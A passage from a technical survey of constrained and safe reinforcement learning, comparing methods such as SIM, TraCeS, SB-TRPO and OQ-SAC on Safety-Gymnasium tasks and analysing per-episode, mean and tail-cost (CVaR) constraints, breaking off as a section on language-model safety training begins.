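Another approach labels complete episodes as good or bad and uses the labels to learn which actions to avoid. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023), an episode is good if it is within budget and its reward reaches a threshold, and bad if it exceeds the budget or its reward falls below a second, lower threshold. A classifier learns which states and actions are typical of bad episodes, and PPO trains the policy to move away from them. The sets of examples grow as training continues.

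The theory concerns an ideal policy that never produces a bad episode and keeps the relative frequencies of the others. If every over-budget episode counts as bad, this policy meets the almost-sure constraint. It may not exist in a random environment, because the same actions can lead to both good and bad episodes. The paper's main proposition also counts an episode as bad only if it is over budget and has at most average reward. A policy can then keep over-budget episodes with above-average reward, and Hoang and colleagues prove only that mean cost stays within the limit.

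On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 18, the method, called SIM, had the highest returns of the methods that met the limit. PPO-Lagrangian came second overall. SIM started from a policy that PPO-Lagrangian had already trained with a looser limit of 28, so part of its advantage may come from that earlier training. Less initial training reduced SIM's returns, though they stayed above PPO-Lagrangian's. Versions of SIM that learned from only good or only bad episodes did worse on the two tasks tested.

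SIM can also work without a cost function if someone labels the unsafe episodes. On two tasks with such labels, it learned safe policies with competitive returns. It cannot learn from good episodes if the starting policy produces almost none, which is likely when the budget is strict.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) addresses the case where the costs and the budget are unknown and only accept or reject labels are available. A neural network assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable. For example, factors of 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.45, and the last step accounts for most of the drop. The negative logarithm of each factor serves as a step cost. These costs add up over the episode, so standard constrained algorithms can use them.

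TraCeS then requires the average predicted probability to be at least 0.9. This approximates a chance constraint that lets one episode in ten be unacceptable. A batch passes if every episode scores 0.9, and also if nine episodes score 1 and the tenth scores 0. Low and colleagues found that TraCeS reliably learned policies that met the constraint across 12 simulated control tasks. It needed far fewer labels than another method that had access to neither the costs nor the budget, and it was competitive with methods that had access to one or both.

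### When no policy is always safe

An almost-sure constraint may have no solution in a random environment, as in Haviv's example. Zhao and colleagues call strict state-wise safety impractical in such environments because the cost of a step can have an unbounded distribution. If no policy satisfies the constraint, every policy in Sauté RL with an infinite penalty has an infinite expected loss, so a nearly safe policy scores no better than a very unsafe one.

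A finite penalty does rank the policies, but it applies at every step after a violation, so the agent can reduce the total by violating the budget later instead of less often. For example, a policy that always exceeds the budget 10 steps before the end of an episode incurs an average penalty of 10n per episode, while one that exceeds it at the start of 5% of its 1,000-step episodes incurs about 50n. With a large n, the agent prefers the first policy, even though it violates the budget in every episode. Applying the penalty once per episode would remove this incentive, and the objective would become E[R] − n × P(C > d), the penalty form of a chance constraint.

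A positive budget makes infeasibility less of a problem in practice. Suppose random disturbances push a robot into a hazard for one step with probability 0.00001 at each step, and no policy can prevent this. Then no policy can satisfy a budget of 25 hazardous steps with probability one, but the chance that disturbances exceed it in a 1,000-step episode is below 10⁻⁷⁰. With a budget of zero, they would violate the constraint in about 1% of episodes.

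### Penalties and averaged gradients

The penalty can also make learning harder. If an untrained policy uses up its budget by step 300, the agent receives no task reward for the other 700 steps. The critic must learn a sudden drop in value at z = 0. Sootla and colleagues note that Safety Gym's small rewards, which suit PPO and TRPO, make the wrapper harder to use. Tetteh and Fleming found that the wrapper failed in environments with dense hazards. Simmer addresses the initial burst of violations, but its stricter early budget can worsen the shortage of task reward.

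A more basic objection is that the constraint applies to each episode but the update still averages over a batch. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the network in the direction

(1/N) × Σ over episodes Σ over steps ∇log π(a_t | s_t, z_t) × A_t,

where N is the number of episodes and A_t is the advantage computed from the modified reward. One over-budget episode among 16 supplies one sixteenth of the terms. If violations are rare, most batches contain no penalised step at all.

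Averaging over episodes is less of a problem here than with a mean constraint. Safe episodes get no extra reward for unused budget, so they cannot cancel a violation, and a large n can make one bad episode outweigh many good ones. The critic also retains information from earlier batches. If it has learned that a low z often leads to a penalty, an action that uses up most of the budget receives a lower advantage even when the episode ends safely. After training, the policy can respond to z in each episode without needing a batch.

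None of this helps with dangers that training has not yet sampled. Zhao and colleagues write in the SCPO paper that an algorithm cannot guarantee strict state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Shields and other methods that block unsafe actions as the agent acts require such knowledge, usually a model of the environment and an explicit definition of what is unsafe.

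## Zero-cost budgets: SB-TRPO

When the budget is zero, the mean constraint and the per-trajectory constraint are equivalent. If every episode has zero cost, the mean is zero. Conversely, since no episode can have negative cost, Markov's inequality implies that the mean is above zero if episodes incur some cost with positive probability.

Discounting does not change which policies satisfy a zero-cost budget, because a late violation still adds some cost. Wachi and colleagues list seven common ways to write a safety constraint, some for whole episodes and some for single steps. If all seven use the same definition of an unsafe step and a threshold of zero, they all require the agent to incur no cost, with probability one.

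A zero budget also avoids some of the difficulties with positive budgets. A batch has a mean cost of zero only if every episode in it has zero cost, so a mean gate and an any-violation gate make the same decisions and dilution is impossible. Violations can't cancel between successive policies either. The agent doesn't need to remember past costs, because it never has any budget left.

Castellano and colleagues reduce the problem with a positive budget to the zero-budget case. As in Sauté RL, they add the remaining budget to the state, but they record a failure only when the agent incurs damage with no budget left. The agent stays within its original budget in every episode if and only if the expected number of failures is zero.

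### Why the equivalence does not settle practice

An algorithm still has to estimate the mean from a finite batch. Twenty episodes without any cost are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a policy that incurs cost in up to 14% of episodes. A high-probability guarantee does not necessarily rule out episodes with cost. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but it limits only each policy's mean cost.

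The equivalence also fails when the mean is even slightly above zero. A mean of 0.1 could come from a cost of 1 in one episode out of ten, or from a cost of 1,000 in one out of ten thousand. Lowering the mean can make more episodes unsafe. If a policy goes from incurring a cost of 100 in 5% of its episodes to incurring a cost of 1 in every episode, its mean cost falls from 5 to 1, but its share of cost-free episodes falls from 95% to zero.

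A mean of exactly zero may also be unattainable. Castellano and colleagues show that whether an action is safe at a given budget depends on which outcomes are possible, however unlikely they are. Neural-network policies for robots usually draw actions from a normal distribution, which gives every range of actions a nonzero probability. If driving straight or nearly straight ahead would take the robot into a hazard, such a policy has a mean cost above zero, though perhaps only slightly.

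### Securing a fraction of the possible cost reduction

In *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) present SB-TRPO, an algorithm designed for a budget of zero. They argue that if any violation would be catastrophic, setting a positive budget confuses what the designer wants with what helps training. In their tests, the cost level at which learning could progress ranged from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the speed-limit and circle tasks.

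Standard algorithms have trouble with a budget of zero. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because measured cost is never below the budget. CPO makes recovery updates, which ignore reward, until it finds a policy with almost no cost. That policy often avoids hazards by barely attempting the task. Learning the task would require temporarily increasing cost, which CPO's constraint forbids, so training gets stuck.

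SB-TRPO instead requires every update to make some progress on cost and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. Let J_R and J_C be mean discounted reward and cost, and let J\* be the lowest mean cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy π_k. The ideal update is:

maximise J_R(π)

subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β × (J_C(π_k) − J\*)

and KL(π_k ‖ π) ≤ δ in every state

The fraction β, which the paper calls the *safety bias*, lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.75 in the main experiments. Suppose β is 0.75, the current mean cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 12. SB-TRPO then chooses the policy with the highest reward among reachable policies that lower the cost by at least 6, to 14 or less. With β = 1, the cost would have to fall to 12, as in CPO's recovery update.

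The practical version limits the average KL divergence over the batch and computes two separate steps. The reward step raises predicted reward as much as the trust region allows, and the cost step lowers predicted cost as much as it allows. Both follow *natural gradients*, the directions that bring the most improvement for a given KL divergence. The algorithm then combines them:

step = (1 − μ) × reward step + μ × cost step

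If the reward step would change predicted cost by u and the cost step would lower it by v, the smallest weight that secures the required reduction is

μ = (u + βv)/(u + v),

or zero if this is negative. For example, if the reward step raises cost by 4 and the cost step lowers it by 8, then μ is 10/12. The combined step lowers cost by 6, which is 75% of 8, and the reward step gets a weight of one sixth. If the reward step has no effect on cost, its weight is a quarter. If it already lowers cost by at least 6, SB-TRPO takes it unchanged.

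Any such combination stays inside the approximate trust region. It isn't always the best allowed step, but Kanwar and colleagues prefer it because the exact solution is often numerically fragile. A line search then shortens the step until the measured KL divergence is within the limit and predicted cost is no higher than before. The line search does not check the fraction β, so a shortened step can achieve less than 75% of the possible cost reduction.

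### What the theorems guarantee

Under the ideal update, mean cost never rises from one policy to the next. If cost stays the same, reward does not fall. If neither changes, the policy has the lowest cost in its trust region and the highest reward among policies there with that cost.

The theorem for the practical update is more limited. If the cost gradient is not zero, a sufficiently short step in the chosen direction lowers mean cost. Reward does not fall either, provided that β is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero, and the angle between the cost step and the reward gradient is at most 90 degrees. When lowering cost conflicts with raising reward, the theorem does not guarantee anything about reward.

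These results assume exact gradients and don't imply that training reaches zero cost. A policy can stop improving at a positive cost if no nearby policy has a lower cost. Like CPO's guarantee, these results concern only the mean cost, so an update can lower the mean while making the worst episodes worse.

### Compared with a gate

A gate with a budget of zero would make a recovery update after every batch that contains a violation. In the published tests on PointGoal2, 68% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violations at the end of training. At that rate, about one in 2,200 batches of 20 episodes would contain no violations, so the gate would almost never allow a reward update. SB-TRPO instead gives reward some weight in every update.

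After a batch without violations, however, SB-TRPO behaves just as a gate would. The main version has no cost critic, so the estimated cost gradient and μ are both zero, and the algorithm takes the full reward step. The line search can't reject unsafe steps either, because the predicted cost is zero for every candidate policy. On CarCircle2, where 99% of episodes had no cost, about two thirds of batches would contain no violations.

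On this task, Kanwar and colleagues observed that policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while. They attribute this to the update, which does not measure distance from unsafe behaviour. C-TRPO's reshaped trust region does include such a measure, but it relies on an estimate of the remaining margin, and a budget of zero leaves no margin.

SB-TRPO scales the cost step to fill the trust region, so the size of a violation has little influence on the size of the step. Multiplying every cost in the batch by 1,000 would leave the update unchanged, and one brief contact with a hazard in 20 episodes triggers as large a cost step as 20 disastrous episodes would. This keeps the algorithm sensitive to rare violations, but it also means that very little data can determine the direction of the step. Within a batch, high-cost episodes still affect the direction more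 than low-cost ones.

### Safety probability and the experiments

The experiments used two speed-limit tasks and the "level 2" versions of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, which have the most hazards. Each method trained for 20 million steps, in 1,000 batches of 20,000, with five random seeds. The baselines included CPO, C-TRPO, P3O and several Lagrangian methods, all with a cost limit of zero. The experiments left out CRPO because its code was not public, so they do not compare SB-TRPO with a pure gate.

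Besides average reward and cost, Kanwar and colleagues report two scores for N episodes with returns R_i and costs C_i:

safety probability = (number of episodes with C_i = 0) / N

safe reward = (sum of R_i over episodes with C_i = 0) / N

Safe reward thus counts an episode with any violation as zero. The table gives safety probability, safe reward and mean cost, in that order.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
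|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 68% / 1.6 / 18 | 86% / −1.3 / 9.3 | 79% / 0.09 / 17 | 64% / −0.02 / 36 |
| CarGoal2 | 66% / 1.4 / 18 | 82% / −0.73 / 13 | 75% / 0.23 / 16 | 52% / 0.36 / 40 |
| PointPush2 | 79% / 0.33 / 8.0 | 77% / −1.2 / 5.8 | 78% / −0.49 / 9.3 | 78% / 0.23 / 15 |
| CarPush2 | 71% / 0.38 / 14 | 93% / −1.3 / 4.2 | 89% / −0.19 / 6.3 | 76% / 0.29 / 28 |
| CarCircle2 | 99% / 7.5 / 0.28 | 99% / 0.96 / 0.98 | 81% / 11 / 18 | 94% / 7.1 / 11 |
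| SwimmerVelocity | 98% / 48 / 0.87 | 99% / −3.8 / 0.016 | 33% / 1.3 / 6.3 | 88% / 94 / 0.22 |

In the goal and push tasks, SB-TRPO had the highest safe reward of these four methods. CPO was often safer, but its rewards were negative, meaning the robot tended to move away from its goal. In videos of CarGoal2, CPO's robot stayed out of the area where the task takes place, while SB-TRPO's steered slowly around obstacles.

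SB-TRPO's advantage was smaller on other tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more safe reward on CarCircle2, and P3O earned about twice as much with the Swimmer, though both had more unsafe episodes than SB-TRPO. With the one-legged Hopper, CPO matched SB-TRPO on both scores. SB-TRPO did worst on PointButton2, where only 47% of its episodes were free of cost.

Kanwar and colleagues describe SB-TRPO as the best balance between safety and task completion. They base this on comparing safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, and safety probability only among methods with positive safe reward. FOCOPS, another trust-region method, had a higher safe reward on PointGoal2 (2.2), but its safety probability of 34% excludes it from the first comparison. These comparisons do not establish whether a safety probability of 68% is good enough for a task in which any violation is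 catastrophic, and Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge that SB-TRPO does not guarantee almost-sure safety on the hardest tasks.

Unlike mean cost, safety probability shows how often episodes include a violation. On PointGoal2, SB-TRPO's mean cost of 18 would meet the usual budget of 25, yet 32% of its episodes included a violation. Those episodes had an average cost of about 56 (18 / 0.32), more than twice that budget.

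With the Swimmer, SB-TRPO's mean cost was four times P3O's, but only 2% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with 12% for P3O. Dividing mean cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average cost per unsafe episode of roughly 40 for SB-TRPO and 2 for P3O, though SB-TRPO's cost varied widely between runs. SB-TRPO is better if every violation is equally unacceptable, but P3O may be better if severity matters.

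Neither measure alone shows this difference. Safe reward also rises when an unsafe episode's negative return is replaced with zero. On PointGoal2, this raised CPO's score slightly, from an average reward of −1.5 to a safe reward of −1.3.

### The safety bias and the critics

Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 on PointButton2 and CarGoal2 made the trained policies safer but reduced their reward, with a nearly linear trade-off between the two. In theory, SB-TRPO aims for zero cost at any positive β, but in practice β also determines how much violation remains after 20 million steps. It therefore partly serves the same purpose as the positive cost threshold that the method was meant to avoid. However, a single value of β worked reasonably well across all tasks, while a suitable threshold varied widely.

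Leaving out the critics made training safer at the same β. With critics, safe reward on CarGoal2 rose from 1.4 to 5.9, but safety probability fell from 66% to 40%. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of violations, which leaves a cost critic with much less to learn from than a reward critic has. Raising β to 0.8 brought safety probability back up to 62% but lowered safe reward to 2.3. Without critics, each update took about one thirteenth as long as an update of C-TRPO, the fastest competitor.

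The researchers also measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient. CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more, so they did not directly raise reward, which suggests that both algorithms spent much of training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly between 60 and 70 degrees on CarCircle2. SB-TRPO's approximations also predicted the reduction in cost accurately, but the researchers compared predictions and results on the same samples, so this check does not measure errors caused by violations missing from the batch.

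### Training with a limit of 15

Kanwar and colleagues retrained four of the competitors with a limit of 15 to test whether they had done poorly only because a limit of zero doesn't suit them. On PointGoal2, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its safety probability fell from 88% to 66%, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. Much of SB-TRPO's advantage over C-TRPO on this task therefore came from the zero limit. On PointPush2, C-TRPO earned more safe reward than SB-TRPO (0.48 against 0.33) but had a lower safety probability (58% against 79%).

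With the Swimmer, the same limit led to violations in almost every episode. C-TRPO's safety probability fell from 97% to 1%, and CPO's from 99% to 0.1%. A robot that gains reward by moving faster can use part of its cost allowance in every episode, whereas most episodes in the navigation tasks incur no cost. The same positive limit can therefore lead to very different violation rates, which supports the paper's objection to substituting one for zero.

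SB-TRPO does not directly apply to positive cost limits, because it keeps lowering cost even when a policy is already within budget. The SB-TRPO paper suggests using its update in place of the recovery updates in CPO or C-TRPO. For an almost-sure budget, such as 25 in every episode, SB-TRPO could instead train on the zero-cost problem produced by Castellano and colleagues' conversion, which adds the remaining budget to the state and assigns a cost only for overspending. A limit on mean cost cannot be converted this way, because it allows some episodes to exceed the budget as long as others stay below it.

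## How large the tails are: a 2026 measurement on Safety-Gymnasium

Most of the results so far report mean cost or the share of episodes over budget, neither of which measures how high the cost gets in the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured this directly in October 2026. On navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs many times the budget, and none of the stricter methods they tried brought those costs within budget, though several methods did so on speed-limit tasks.

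Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes without exploration noise, so the robot always took the policy's mean action. In this study, a policy is *tail-safe* if its CVaR at 0.1, the average cost of its ten worst episodes, is at most the budget of 25. Most results average three training runs. All policies for a task faced the same 100 random seeds, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

Each tail estimate is noisy because it is based on ten episodes. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 500 in 5% of its episodes and zero in the rest. Its true CVaR is 250, but the standard error with 100 episodes is about 110. Most of the navigation results are so far above 25 that such errors would not change the conclusion.

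### Five standard algorithms

The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of all cost that falls in the worst tenth of episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Share of cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
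| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. Its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 139, and the other ninety averaged about 6. The other eight combinations also exceeded the budget on average, so a table of mean costs would have shown that they were unsafe.

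Policies that achieved less had their cost more concentrated in a few episodes. This may be because a robot that hardly moves avoids hazards in most episodes, but stays in a hazard for hundreds of steps if it drifts into one. In plots of cost over time, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches, which fits this explanation.

A later experiment on PointPush1 produced two more policies with this pattern, both with a return of about zero. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. OQ-SAC, a method described below, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Tetteh and Fleming give OQ-SAC's ratio as 10.2, but CVaR at 0.1 cannot exceed ten times the mean. The excess comes from rounding, since a mean of 20.4 would give a ratio of exactly 10. Almost all of this policy's cost therefore falls in the worst tenth of its episodes.

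Training also lasted only one million steps, a tenth of the usual length in the CPO, C-TRPO and SteinGate comparisons. That allows 50 updates at OmniSafe's default batch size. In the SteinGate experiments, CPO's within-budget episodes on PointGoal1 had an average return of 19, so its return of 2.9 here may partly reflect undertraining.

### Four stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether stricter constraints could reduce the tail without losing the return. They trained 38 policies, each with a single seed.

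| Method | What it changes | PointGoal1 runs | PointButton1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | Chooses between reward and safety in each state | 13 | 0 |
| Budget as state | Adds the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL | 4 | 0 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | Adjusts the cost penalty according to the tail of recent episodes | 8 | 4 |
| Quantile-CVaR critic | Penalises actions by the upper tail of their predicted cost | 4 | 5 |

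Feasibility gating differs from the gates in CRPO and SteinGate because it decides state by state, so one batch can contribute to both reward and safety updates. A critic V_h learns how close the next violation is. Its training target is

max(v, γ × V_h at the next step),

where v is 1 if the current step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a violation is certain to occur in k steps, V_h is γ^k. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.90 for a violation ten steps away and 0.37 for one a hundred steps away. In states where V_h is low, the policy maximises return. Elsewhere, it minimises V_h. The critic does not count violations, so a brief contact with a hazard and a stay of 500 steps have the same value beforehand.

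The tail-driven multiplier used the ten most recent training episodes, so CVaR at 0.1 was the cost of the worst episode. Some runs used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation instead of CVaR.

The standard 100-episode evaluation covered 17 policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, and none was tail-safe. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Methods with a multiplier kept a high return only when the multiplier was close to zero, and their mean costs were then far over budget. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero at every setting tested, and CVaR ranged from 200 to 420.

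Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot has to pass through, which makes it hard to penalise danger without also penalising the task. They acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the cause. If robots that barely move sometimes get stuck in hazards, that would also explain why heavier penalties could raise the tail.

The SteinGate results suggest that longer training might help. After 10 million steps on PointGoal1, SteinGate had a return of 9.8 and reportedly stayed within budget 98.7% of the time. If that figure counts single episodes rather than batch averages, the worst tenth of episodes could have an average cost above 130 only if the 1.3% that went over budget averaged more than 800.

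### Why caution can prevent learning

A strict tail constraint can stop an agent from exploring enough to find a safe way to do the task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze. A short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes. A longer path always has a cost of 4. The short path's mean cost of 4.7 is within the budget of 5, but only the long path keeps the worst 5% of episodes within budget.

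SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean, took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC, which constrains CVaR, found the long path in six. In the other four it got stuck and took neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long one. Their own method, ORAC, found the long path in all ten. When the guard was present in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC succeeded in three runs and ORAC in eight.

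ORAC trains several critics and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. While collecting data, it uses the high end of their reward estimates and the low end of their cost estimates, which encourages the agent to try actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

### OQ-SAC on eight tasks

OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's adaptation of ORAC. It has three reward critics and three cost critics. Each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles of future cost, and the average of the four highest serves as its estimate of tail cost. To explore, the algorithm shifts each action slightly in the direction that most increases

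(mean reward estimate + 2 × its standard deviation) − λ × (mean tail-cost estimate − its standard deviation),

where the standard deviations measure disagreement among the critics. The policy itself trains on the mean estimates, without these optimistic adjustments.

The multiplier λ is fixed at 20 to 30 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards are much smaller. Because λ is fixed, the budget does not appear in the training objective, and a designer has to choose a λ that happens to produce a tail-safe policy.

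The table gives return, mean cost and CVaR at 0.1, in that order.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 | 3,146 / 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 | 517 / 7.5 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 171 / 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 | 551 / 52 / 54 |
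| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 5.5 / 90 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 7.0 / 71 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 | 4.0 / 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | 0.6 / 49 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe in at least one run on every task. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

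The largest improvements on the speed-limit tasks did not come from reducing a rare tail. On HalfCheetah, both Lagrangian methods had mean costs more than twelve times the budget. OQ-SAC's success there shows that a strong fixed penalty can stop a robot from speeding, but not that it can remove a few very costly episodes from a policy that otherwise stays within budget.

Neither of OQ-SAC's two main components was necessary. On Hopper, replacing the tail estimate with the mean raised return from 877 to 1,246, with a CVaR of 0.5. Removing the exploratory shift instead gave a return of 1,162 and a CVaR of 5.4. Both variants were also tail-safe on HalfCheetah. The researchers did not remove both components at once, and every variant kept the fixed multiplier.

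Ordinary Lagrangian methods were also tail-safe in some settings with lower cost targets. Only a mean cost of 2.5 or less guarantees a safe tail, but targets of 5 and 10 were sometimes enough. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a target of 10 and a return of 1,693, and on Hopper with a target of 5 and a return of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Hopper with a target of 5 and a return of 1,319, but not on HalfCheetah at any tested target. Each setting had one training run.

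Tetteh and Fleming also tested WCSAC with a normal-distribution cost model. It was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. Its return on Ant was −683. The comparison does not show which cost model is better, because WCSAC used a multiplier of 5 on every task, while OQ-SAC's was four to six times as large and varied by task.

### When a tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming call a tail controllable if a method can bring it within budget while keeping a return comparable to a riskier policy's. They propose that this happens where safe, high-return episodes are frequent. In 200 episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, and the median returns of these safe episodes were 2,931 and 2,962. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. On PointGoal2, safe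 episodes had almost no return.

This evidence is partly circular. A tail-safe policy keeps at least 90% of its episodes within budget, so one with a high return will almost always produce many safe, high-return episodes. To predict whether a tail is controllable, researchers would have to measure how often such episodes occur before applying the tail constraint.

One comparison comes closer to this, though with one policy per task it is only an illustration. A SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah had separate groups of low-cost and high-cost episodes, with 85 of 200 above a cost of 250, so it already had a group of low-cost episodes to build on. On PointButton1, only 6 of 200 episodes exceeded 250, but costs were spread more evenly.

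The type of task is another possible explanation. All the tasks with a controllable tail were speed-limit tasks, and all the others were navigation tasks. A running robot controls its own speed, whereas a navigating robot faces a new layout in each episode. To separate the effect of hazards from that of task type, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using OQ-SAC with λ = 0.06 and one training run per setting.

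| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean return of those episodes | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were within budget, but the ten worst had a total cost of 1,162. Four of those ten were within budget and together contributed at most 100, so the six over-budget episodes averaged between 177 and 194. A high share of safe episodes therefore does not guarantee a safe tail. The policy had failed to learn the task, so this result does not contradict the claim about episodes that are both safe and high in return.

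The one-hazard policy is harder for the proposed account to explain. 90% of its episodes were safe and had a high return, but the other ten averaged 40.9. A larger λ might still control this tail. Trying several values of λ with one hazard would have been a more direct test than changing the number of hazards at a fixed λ.

### Tail measurements in other studies

ORAC's results suggest that cost tails on navigation tasks can be easier to control than those experiments imply. McCarthy and colleagues used PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with longer simulation steps, 400-step episodes and a budget of 10, which is 2.5% of steps, the same proportion as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. They trained for 5 million steps with ten seeds and tested each policy for 100 episodes. The table gives return, mean cost and CVaR at 0.25 for SAC-Lagrangian and for the two methods trained to limit that CVaR.

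| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 35.1 / 15.5 / 31.0 | 32.1 / 3.9 / 10.6 | 32.8 / 3.9 / 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | 14.6 / 19.7 / 36.1 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 11.4 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC reduced the average cost of the worst quarter to the budget while keeping 93% of SAC-Lagrangian's return. The total cost of the worst tenth cannot exceed that of the worst quarter, so CVaR at 0.1 is at most 2.5 times CVaR at 0.25. ORAC's worst tenth therefore averaged at most 25, or 2.5 times its budget, compared with at least 4.4 times for the standard algorithms in Tetteh and Fleming's first table. The longer training may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different simulation steps, multipliers and CVaR estimates.

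The CVaR estimate made a large difference in McCarthy and colleagues' own tests. When WCSAC averaged the highest predicted quantiles, CVaR at 0.5 was 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1, both over the budget of 10. With a different formula, the results were 9.0 and 13.0. That formula is

CVaR(a) = the minimum over b of [b + E[max(0, C − b)] / a].

For a fixed threshold b, this is an ordinary mean, which is easier to optimise. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the quantile-CVaR critic that failed on PointGoal1 averaged the highest quantiles, so its failure may be partly due to the estimate rather than the task.

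Other evaluations give only indirect evidence about tails. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) adjusts the penalty using the average cost of the worst half of recent episodes, but even if that average is 25, the worst tenth can average 125. The method's mean cost on PointGoal1 was 16.9, so its CVaR at 0.1 could be as high as 169. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, its reported mean cost was 0.00, so its CVaR at 0.1 must be close to zero. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a mean cost of at most 0.03 across 11 environments, including speed-limit tasks, so CVaR at 0.1 was at most about 0.3.

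Some researchers report how often and how far episodes exceed the budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, ask both questions of policies that adapt to new tasks without further training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* defines a violation rate, the share of training episodes over budget, and a violation magnitude, the average excess in those episodes. Their product is E[max(0, C − d)], so setting b = d in the formula above gives

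CVaR(a) ≤ d + (violation rate × violation magnitude) / a.

If 5% of episodes exceed a budget of 25 by an average of 100, CVaR at 0.1 is between 62.5 and 75. This is because the over-budget episodes average 125 and make up half of the worst tenth, while the other half have costs between 0 and 25. In its ranking, *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, instead counts an algorithm as safe in an environment if its cost is below 25.

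## Average and per-prompt safety constraints in language-model training

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, an episode is usually one answer to one prompt. A developer can require the answers to be harmless on average over many prompts, or require every answer to be harmless. The most common methods limit the average. They often use costs that can be negative, so a very safe answer can offset more of a harmful answer's cost than a safe episode can in the robot benchmarks.

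### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

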